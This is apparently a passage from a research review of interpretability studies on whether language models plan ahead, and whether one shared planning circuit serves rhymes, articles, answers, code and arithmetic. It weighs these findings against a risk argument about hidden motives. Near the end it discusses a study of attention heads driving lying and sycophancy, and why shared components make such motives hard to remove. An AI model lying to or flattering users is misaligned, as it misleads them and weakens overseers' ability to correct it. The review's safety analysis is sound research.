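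Jacopin proposes that depth matters more than parameter count. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and can carry a rhyme through to the output, while Llama 3.2 1B has 16 and rhymes unreliably. In the Llama model, rhyming words appear in the middle layers and then fade. Jacopin calls this a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design. Ma and Rui's results weaken it, because their one-billion-parameter Llama switched rhymes in most completions when they patched the last word. Depth also doesn't guarantee a line-break site, since Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and shows none.

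*Planning or Improvisation?* places the change from choosing rhymes late to planning them early between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it assumes is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it studies. That range is too wide to be a very useful prediction. Haiku's training also differs from that of the open models, so size may not explain the difference in planning.

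The largest model in these studies has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, so the weak backward planning in these models is poor evidence that frontier models lack it. If anything, the trend within Qwen-3 suggests that frontier models do plan backward, but none of these studies tested a model large enough to show how far the trend continues.

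## Whether rhymes, articles, answers and code use the same planning circuit

Evidence that a model plans the rhyme in a couplet doesn't show whether it uses the same machinery for other tasks. Testing premise 2 of the risk argument, that one planning mechanism serves many tasks, requires comparing tasks within a single model. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, using tasks simple enough for small open-weight models: choosing between "a" and "an", making a verb agree with a number, answering questions and writing short Python programs. Most found that the model used different components for different tasks. But the evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest, and some of the tasks barely involve planning.

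### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the word that determines which is correct. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded which article each of five Qwen-3 models would write next. Each prompt began with one completed example to show the models the format.

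Only 105 of the descriptions call for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When "an" was needed, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes wrote "an", and the one with 14 billion wrote "an" over 80% of the time.

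In the largest model's attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote "acc", the start of that word, which in turn activate features that promote "an". To test the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen used an automatic rule to pick out such planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

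Zeroing these features made a correct "an" less likely. Boosting them fivefold helped when a model had failed to predict "an", but boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not. Neither zeroing nor boosting these features had much effect where the right answer was "a". This makes sense if models default to "a" and need information about the coming word only to choose "an".

Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already had some of the connections from the planned word to the article. When these models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded.

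Most of the effect of the planning features, such as those for "accountant", must pass through other features, probably including the ones that promote "an". The researchers tested a simpler explanation, in which the "accountant" features promote "an" directly and some other mechanism promotes both articles whenever a noun is due. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped.

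A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit and begin it like any long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a second task, in which the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and needs "is" because the answer is 1. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit. They also tested Spanish articles and Chinese measure words, which go between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread".

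| Task | What the model has to anticipate | Performance on the rarer form | Effect of changing the planned word's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | The sound of the next word | "An" reliable only at 14B | Large for "an", almost none for "a" |
| is / are | Whether the number is 1 | "Is" perfect from 8B upwards, just below chance at 4B | Large for "is" |
| el / la | The gender of a Spanish noun | "La" right at most 60% of the time | Little |
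| Chinese measure words | The kind of thing counted | Not scored (ten examples) | Switches to the measure word for another noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more in larger models |

In the counting task, the small models could do the subtraction, but they failed because they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. They wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They failed the Spanish task for a different reason. They had few features active for the planned noun, and those features responded to the English word, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

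*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that carries information about how a word begins, and reports that it causally affects the choice between "a" and "an". It hypothesizes that a model predicts the next word and then uses that word's sound to choose the article. Rhymes also depend on sound, so this would be a natural place to look for a representation that articles and verse share.

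### Piecemeal planning

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3's planning abilities are "piecemeal". Its successful planning circuits share a template, but articles and couplets have distinct mechanisms.

Their explanation is based on training loss, the prediction error that training reduces. "A" and "an" are so common in English text that repeatedly choosing the wrong one adds substantially to the loss. Couplets are much rarer, so a small model with limited capacity may learn to plan for articles but not for lines of verse. Learning to plan for articles also wouldn't help much with verse, because each kind of ending needs its own preparation.

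Results from the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, fit this account. These models did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", although they could also work out the number. The article task resembles ordinary web text, while the counting task resembles the maths that instruction tuning emphasises. If tuning had improved a single planner used for both tasks, both scores would probably have risen.

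The rest of the case for piecemeal planning is less direct, because it relies on how the graphs look and which tasks each model can do rather than on a count of the features or heads the circuits share. Uneven success across tasks is weak evidence, because even a fully shared planner would fail without a goal to work from. This may have happened in Spanish, where features for the planned noun were mostly missing. Choosing a goal is also harder in couplets, since "handles financial records" almost determines "accountant" while a rhyme leaves dozens of possible endings.

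The last step of the circuit is better evidence, because features that promote "an" are useful for little besides articles. At least this step is therefore specific to its task. A general planner would also need an earlier component that could take any goal and find what has to come before it. The graphs don't show one, but they hold attention fixed, so a component that works through attention might not appear in them.

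Another experiment suggests that inserting a goal into a model doesn't automatically make the model prepare for it. The researchers strengthened planning features from the article task while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. These features control the article after "Someone who handles financial records is", but they do much less to prepare for the word in other contexts. For the risk argument, this means that a motive able to activate a word's features might lead the model to write the word without planning for it.

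### Rhymes and answers in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues compared rhyming with question answering. They chose 20 nouns, half beginning with a vowel and half with a consonant, and wrote questions that suggested each one. They also wrote neutral questions that could be answered with either of two nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". Two worked examples in the prompt showed the model that it should answer with an article and a noun.

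Maar's team made steering vectors with the same averaging method they used for rhymes. The vectors pushed the models from one noun towards another, and the team added them near the end of the question. In all 23 models, the target noun became more common and the article shifted to match. For example, a model steered from "elephant" towards "whale" would write "an" less often and "a" more often, before it had written either noun. Steering worked quite well on neutral questions, but on suggestive ones it produced the target noun much less often than a question about that noun normally would. The team think this is because the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one is not enough.

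They also ran a small counting test on Gemma 3 27B, with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering this prompt towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer themselves, without steering, the model never followed it with "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. But this was one of the best prompts, and over the whole test set, steering produced the target number less than a tenth of the time.

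Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" in their abstract, but they report in the body that rhymes and answers "involve distinct circuits". In Gemma 2 9B, they found that the two tasks relied on different attention heads. The two statements are compatible only if "mechanism" refers to a general pattern rather than to particular components.

The two heads that carry most of the rhyme plan, L30H3 (head 3 in layer 30) and L31H15, contribute little to question answering. Most of the relevant processing for that task happens in later layers, where L39H13 seems particularly important. The researchers describe the circuits as similar in shape but different in detail.

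This comes closest in these studies to testing premise 2 directly, because the same team examined two planning tasks in the same model. But the test is brief, the evidence on the rhyme heads comes from four couplets, and the researchers give no figures for how much each head matters in question answering.

Another problem with comparing heads is that a model stores the information for the two tasks in different places. A model writing a rhyme has to retrieve a sound from the end of a line and use it several words later. A model answering "What large mammal is endangered?" chooses its article as the first word of the answer. A model might therefore need different heads to fetch the information for the two tasks, even if it then processed that information in the same way.

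Such common processing could happen in the later layers. In rhyming, patching the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 reproduces almost the whole effect of steering. The final MLPs also determine the output in question answering, so some of the same blocks are probably active in both tasks. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found, for other circuits, that two tasks can share an MLP block while relying on different neurons inside it. Even if the neurons were the same, they might be doing a job that every token requires, such as converting a concept into a word. A motive that controlled that stage could change what the model writes, but the stage would not provide a way to plan.

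### Rhymes and facts in Llama 3.2 1B

Jacopin counted the attention heads that overlapped between rhyming and factual recall in a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. For factual recall, Jacopin took 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects, replaced the activations at one subject with those from the other, and recorded which heads changed their attention most. For rhymes, Jacopin used the feature interventions from the tests described earlier.

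Five attention heads ranked among the ten most responsive in at least two of the rhyme prompts, but none of them was in the top ten for facts. The rhyme heads were in layers 5 to 11 of the 16-layer model, while the fact heads were mostly nearer the end. Jacopin still sees a pattern common to both tasks, called prolepsis, in which the model settles on an answer early, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it.

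The zero overlap is unsurprising, because five heads picked at random from the model's 512 would all miss a given top ten about 90% of the time. It is consistent with unrelated mechanisms, but it also depends heavily on which rhyme heads are counted. Four of the five recur only in the same two prompts. In single prompts, the ten most responsive rhyme heads include up to three of the top ten for facts, whereas two random sets of ten would share only 0.2 heads on average. L15H8, which responded most often in factual recall, was also the most responsive head for one of the rhymes.

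Jacopin treats this overlap as incidental because the shared heads did not recur across rhyme prompts. That may be right, and late heads could also respond to almost any large change in the output, which would produce overlap without a common function. But with only four or five rhyme prompts, it is hard to tell whether the overlap is incidental.

A more basic limitation is that neither task clearly involves planning. The rhyme intervention came after the rest of the line was in place, and recalling that Paris is the capital of France doesn't require working backwards. The study therefore compares two ways of selecting the next word, and even a much larger version would provide little evidence about whether a model that plans in two tasks uses the same planner for both.

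### Planning and improvising in code

Code looks like a better place to find general planning, since what a program needs early on often depends on what comes later. Nainani and colleagues applied their planning test to the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of short Python exercises.

The test gave a clear verdict on only 24 of the 60 problems, with 13 counted as planning and 11 as improvisation.

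In one planning case, the model has to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. Its solution begins with "digits.sort()". Just before the model writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 promotes "sort". When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests. The model apparently writes "digits" because it is about to sort them. This resembles writing "an" before "accountant", since the planned word is only a couple of tokens away.

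Another planning case is harder to accept. The task is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani's team trace a plan for the "2" in this formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find". But "find" seems to come from the opening instruction, before the model has read what to find, so a feature there can hardly represent a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model write a faulty recursive program, though disturbing the prompt so early could have caused that. The team acknowledge that some features that pass their test mostly promote tokens unrelated to the task.

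The team found no clear rule for when the model plans. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar problems, and even from one token to the next within a program. It improvised its rhyme for "grab it" but planned parts of its code. This counts against a planner that runs all the time. But the study doesn't compare the circuits behind the 13 planning cases, so the results fit a single mechanism that the model uses only occasionally as well as they fit 13 unrelated ones.

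The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones, which might just be harder. The tuned version scored 100% on both because the researchers had selected problems that it solved. The base model's mistakes are more informative than the scores. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right one. On the digits problem, it worked toward "max" and never sorted. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses a target but does not create the ability to plan.

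Nobody has yet compared the rhyme and code circuits in Gemma 2 2B head by head or feature by feature, and the available features may make that difficult. Jacopin searched 2.5 million transcoder features for the model and found none specific to programming. For example, features that promoted "for" also promoted translations of the English preposition, such as the German "für". Nainani's team could still find code planning because they looked for features that promote a particular token, whatever else those features do.

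### Other comparisons across tasks

Several other studies compare planning across tasks without identifying the circuits behind it. Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text as a control for their couplet experiments. These probes predicted eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme word is on average eight tokens after the line break. Models therefore don't seem to keep equally detailed information about distant words in every kind of text, though part of the gap arises because the first line of a couplet already narrows down the rhyme.

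*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference between two artificial tasks. When models had to find a path through a network, their early computation contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily with distance. How far ahead a model's computation reaches therefore seems to depend on the task, but the study did not measure whether the models use this information.

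*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed language models' scores on a benchmark of eight planning tasks and found that two underlying abilities explained the scores better than one. The first covers questions such as whether an action is possible and what it would lead to. The second covers which situations are reachable and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way. Test scores can't settle whether a model uses one circuit or several, because one circuit could be better at some kinds of question than others, and separate circuits could improve together as models grow.

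The newest comparison looks at components and points to partial sharing. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies how a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, moves from one panel of an image to the next. Different attention heads handle different steps, such as reading the next panel and choosing the output language. In a second task, which involved a list, the study found 16 heads at the point where the model reads the next panel. Of these, 11 belong to a previously published set of 100 "Gaze Heads", compared with about 1.4 expected by chance. Most of the heads that read panels in the main task also belong to this set, but the heads for most other steps do not.

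Two tasks can therefore use the same few heads for one step and different heads for the rest. A researcher who compared whole circuits and found little overlap could miss this. But the tasks here share a way of reading from an image, which would be useful whether or not the model was planning.

### What separate heads leave open

Together, the studies support a shared template much better than shared components. They are weaker evidence that no common planner exists. Attention heads mainly move information, so the part of a planner that works out what has to come before the goal could be in the MLPs. It could also be spread over many components, each with too small an effect to stand out.

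Features for ordinary words, such as "accountant" in Qwen-3, are the clearest candidates for something that different tasks share. A motive could influence several circuits through these features, but the children's story experiment suggests the effect would be patchy.

It is also unclear how far results from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters apply to much larger ones. The training-loss explanation predicts that larger models will plan in more situations, but not whether they will use more circuits or a more general one. If a model had to plan in hundreds of situations, one general procedure might be easier to learn than hundreds of special ones, but a large model also has room for the special ones. Small models have the least room for separate circuits, yet they don't seem to have merged the few planning circuits they have, perhaps because merging two or three would bring little benefit.

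Hanna and Ameisen point out that some circuits are similar in models of very different sizes. Gemma-2-2B, for example, answers questions that combine two facts in much the same way as Claude. But this compares different models on the same task, and even then planning circuits don't always match. The planning site that Ma and Rui found at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is missing from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

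Disabling components would be a stronger test than only copying their outputs. In Gemma 2 9B, researchers could switch off L30H3 and L31H15 and check whether the model still matches its articles to its answers, then switch off L39H13 and check whether it still prepares its rhymes. If each change impaired only one task, the evidence for separate circuits would be much stronger. If switching off a group of MLP neurons stopped the model's preparation for rhymes and for answers but left it able to write fluent text, that would be the first good evidence of a shared planner.

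## Small mechanisms that serve many tasks

Language models use some small mechanisms for many tasks, although nobody has found a planner that they use this way. The clearest example of such a mechanism is a rule for adding last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model uses in plain sums, astronomical tables and lists of academic references. The rule is a heuristic, since it represents no future step. So a network can be a "bag of heuristics", as researchers sometimes describe it, and still use one heuristic for many tasks.

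### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer to several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature, which works like one entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

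The model needs the lookup step because of how features work. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and the two numbers in a sum contribute to that total separately. If p(a, b) is the feature's total input for the problem a + b, then:

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and activates when the total passes a threshold. To detect "the sum is 5", it must activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same numbers in the same positions, so their combined contributions are the same, and at least one of these pairs must also pass the threshold. The feature would therefore also respond to a pair that doesn't add up to 5. Because such a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers, the model first needs features for particular combinations of digits.

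Ameisen's team tested the two paths by reversing features (setting them to the negative of their normal values). Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. Reversing the size features disrupted the estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path. The match with ordinary arithmetic isn't perfect, since reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

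### The same rule outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for other places where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements, which had no plus sign and no request to add anything. The earlier measurements had each lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that the team recognised from simple sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed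 from 1995 to 1998.

The swap changed the last digit as addition predicts, which is good evidence of a shared component. Swapping a feature that was active in the citation but didn't affect the year would not have changed the digit.

A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it must work out 9 without writing it. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9". But other features respond to the type of expression, and when they indicate that a multiplication is still to come, later circuits use the 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey's team suggest that this may be a general way for the model to reuse its circuits, though one graph is weak evidence for that.

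These findings don't explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. That matters for planning, which requires choosing when to use a mechanism as well as having it.

### One antonym circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found similar circuits in the three languages and could separately change the parts for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the output language.

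To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then wrote a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it write the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features worked only at about four times their normal strength, though this threshold was similar in all three languages.

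The antonym circuit can therefore apply one procedure to different inputs, much as a general planner would have to apply one procedure to different goals. As far as anyone knows, the Sokoban network had no separate setting for its goal. But finding an antonym doesn't involve choosing steps, so the antonym circuit shows only that a model can learn to keep a procedure separate from its inputs.

How much the languages share depends on what researchers count. Of the 27 features in the groups the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in both French and Chinese but matter much more in one of them. English seems to be the default, since the features for "large" tend to have stronger links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The graphs also omit an important link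 between the antonym features and "large", because it works by changing where attention heads attend.

The team compared translations of whole paragraphs and found that they shared the most features in the middle layers. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. But finding an opposite is arguably the same task in any language. The citation example is better evidence of sharing between different tasks, because supplying a publication year has little in common with answering a sum.

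### Narrow rules and what they add up to

The "bag of heuristics" description of arithmetic comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined individual MLP neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron was strongly active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. Other neurons responded to properties such as whether a number was even. None of these rules picks out 158 on its own, but their small effects add up to the right answer.

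An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is consistent with each answer depending on several overlapping rules.

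About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. The rest also mattered for at least one of the other three, so even these narrow rules were often shared between tasks. The prompts were all bare arithmetic problems, however, so we can't tell from the study whether the neurons also help with dates or prices. Haiku's lookup feature has many uses, although it is the same kind of narrow rule, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

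Nikankin and colleagues compare their finding with a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. That network seems to work out the position from many local rules. Some of its neurons respond to a few patterns of pieces that all make a move to one particular square legal. Each of these neurons is useful only for that square, so Othello-GPT's rules are narrow in their use as well as in what triggers them.

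Even so, the contrast between heuristics and algorithms can mislead. An ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves also checks each square for certain patterns. If it made all those checks at once, as a transformer does, they might look like a set of unrelated rules. One way to tell an algorithm from a set of unrelated rules is to look for a short description that explains all the checks.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a description for part of the addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, and sorted them into groups that each track the sum on a cycle of a certain length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The neurons for a cycle of 2 register only whether the sum is odd or even, and those for a cycle of 10 register its last digit. Together the groups represent the sum, although each neuron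 on its own looks like a crude heuristic.

The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers confirmed this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the part that represents the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the August question into a different sum, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from months to sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct.

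Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP only cut it to 86%. By the researchers' measure, 16 of the 28 were important for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours, so each of these tasks shares most, but not all, of the neurons with ordinary addition.

Feucht and colleagues also examined questions the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of their tests on such questions, the activations contained the correct sum (30 in this example). The shared addition had often worked, but the model had failed to turn the sum into a month. The study covers only one model and only forward addition, so it doesn't show how models handle questions that count backward, such as "four months before July". Still, no study of planning has yet produced such direct evidence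 that two tasks use the same components.

### What overlap figures can show

Much of the earlier evidence for reuse came from counting attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, the 2023 study behind the 78% figure, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must supply "Matthew". Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. In the other task, the model must recall the colour of an object from a list. Here the repeated word is the object, and it guides where the copying heads attend.

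The heads that reduce attention to wrong answers were also active in the colour task, but didn't help because they reduced attention to all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This repair is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because the later heads responded as expected from the name circuit.

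*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits overlap even between unrelated tasks, which makes the 78% figure look weaker. When circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how the researchers identified the circuits. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points.

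The study also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. High overlap between the circuits for two tasks can therefore reflect the method more than the tasks.

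Tasks that need the same computation seem to share more attention heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task share 73% of the heads that represent it. Unrelated tasks often use different heads.

Sharing may also increase with model size. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the ten most important heads for each of two hidden triggers, one that makes a model switch to French and one that makes it switch to German. The triggers had three of these heads in common in a one-billion-parameter model, five at eight billion and six at 24 billion. This fits the idea that larger models merge similar circuits, but switching to French and switching to German are almost the same task.

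A shared head may also do different work in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* gave models the same facts about which points had arrows between them, then asked either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether an arrow led straight from A to C. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. The tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B used two simpler questions, each about a single arrow. Adding a vector to the early activations made the same heads respond to a different fact, although the written question had not changed.

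Low overlap between the heads found for different tasks can also be misleading. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component that worked across relations. The different heads for rhymes and answers in Gemma 2 9B are therefore weaker evidence of separate planners than they may seem. To settle such cases, researchers have to move activations from one task to the other, as Feucht's team did.

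### Plans without a general planner

A model with many parts shared across tasks might be able to plan in many domains without a general planner. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Microsoft's Phi-4. They recorded activations while the model wrote out solutions to several kinds of problem, including competition mathematics and finding a short route through a set of cities. They grouped similar activations, worked out which step each group seemed to represent, and made a steering vector for it.

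The vector for travelling to the nearest unvisited city raised the share of routes that followed this rule by up to 56%. Some vectors also worked on a different kind of problem from the one they came from. When the researchers added vectors from competition mathematics during a route problem, Phi-4 produced more routes, and a larger share of them followed the nearest-city rule.

The team also combined steps in Llama-3-8B by adding a vector for finding the end of a path to one for finding the largest reward. The model could then pick the end point with the largest reward almost as well as when it had worked examples. The same method failed in some other models.

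These parts overlap, despite their separate labels. The nearest-city vector also raised the number of different routes by up to 72% and roughly doubled the number of words about checking. Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to routes may therefore come from a general increase in thoroughness. But the experiments make it plausible that models reuse steps such as proposing, comparing and checking.

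Suppose a model uses the same three steps to plan a delivery round and to decide how to answer an angry customer. It plans in both cases, but no single component does the planning. The second premise of the risk argument, that one planning mechanism serves many tasks, would be false as stated. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how it combines the steps.

A model may have learned a separate mechanism for each domain, as Qwen-3 seems to have done for articles and couplets. In that case, the risk argument is much weaker. A model with a slight tendency to keep people talking could compare two replies, but it could not work out which would prolong the conversation without first being trained on something similar.

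But the model may be able to arrange the steps as a new problem requires. The argument then still applies in a different form, because a bad motive could influence whatever selects and orders the steps. Haiku's use of addition in a citation is only weak evidence of this flexibility, since the model had probably seen many citations in training and could have learned that use separately. The more unfamiliar the problems a model can solve, the harder it is to explain its success by arrangements it had already learned. Shared parts mostly weaken the argument when it is applied to the small models in the planning studies, but for the most capable models it seems more likely that the argument still applies in its changed form.

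A motive could also act through a single shared part. If many plans depend on the same comparison step, a slight bias in that step towards options that prolong a conversation would affect all of them, even if the motive did not direct the planning from the start. Leela's preference for safe moves worked somewhat like this, since it changed which move Leela chose without guiding the look-ahead.

This arrangement would also be harder to fix. Wentworth's proposal to replace the goal of a model's search process requires a search process with an identifiable goal, and a model built from shared parts might not have one. Removing a shared part would also impair the useful tasks that rely on it, just as removing Llama's addition neurons impairs its ability to do ordinary sums.

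*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies attention heads that contribute both to lying and to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In the largest models tested, these heads were sufficient to produce the behaviour but not uniquely necessary for it. Other components could apparently produce it too, so removing these heads might not be enough to stop it.

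## The shared workspace reported in Claude models

Haiku's addition and antonym circuits each do one job, though the model uses them in many kinds of text. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that newer Claude models have something more general, a small set of representations that circuits for many tasks can read. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls this set a global workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which the brain's specialised systems share information through a common store of limited capacity. Whether or not the comparison with the brain holds, the finding is the strongest evidence so far that a language model has a shared medium for reasoning. Such a medium could serve one planner or many separate ones.

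### Reading the words a model is ready to say

The team first looked for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. These are a sensible place to look for plans, since a planned word is one the model will say later. To find them, the team built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, by measuring the effects of small changes. A slight change to the residual stream at one token in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. For small changes, the effect is roughly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions.

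A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up a representation's general effect with the use that this one prompt makes of it. The team therefore averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all prompts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and feed the result into the model's usual output stage:

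lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones this activation would make the model more likely to output, on average across contexts.

The logit lens, a version of which Sandmann's team used on Leela, leaves out J_ℓ, so it works well only where a middle layer encodes words much as the last layer does. Gurnee's team compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known but unstated step, and the J-lens found the step more reliably in all six. But the J-lens's readings make little sense in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token, so most of the tests concern the layers in between.

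The lens gives each vocabulary word a direction in a layer's activations, called a J-lens vector, that raises the word's score. Because there are more words than dimensions, almost any activation could be written as a mixture of these vectors. The researchers therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations they can build by adding only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such mixture. It never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in the models' activations.

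The main test is a coordinate swap, which exchanges two words inside the model. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant" (the numbers are invented). After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. In symbols, V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the words, c holds the amount of each word in h, and σ exchanges the two amounts:

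h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

At double strength, the researchers add twice the change, so the activation in the example would end up with −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant".

### Swapping a step the model never writes

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do this, it has to identify the animal, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the answer changed to "6".

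They repeated the test on 50 prompts that link two facts through an unstated step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the hidden step, "spider", for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that later layers use "spider" to work out the number. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", so that swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

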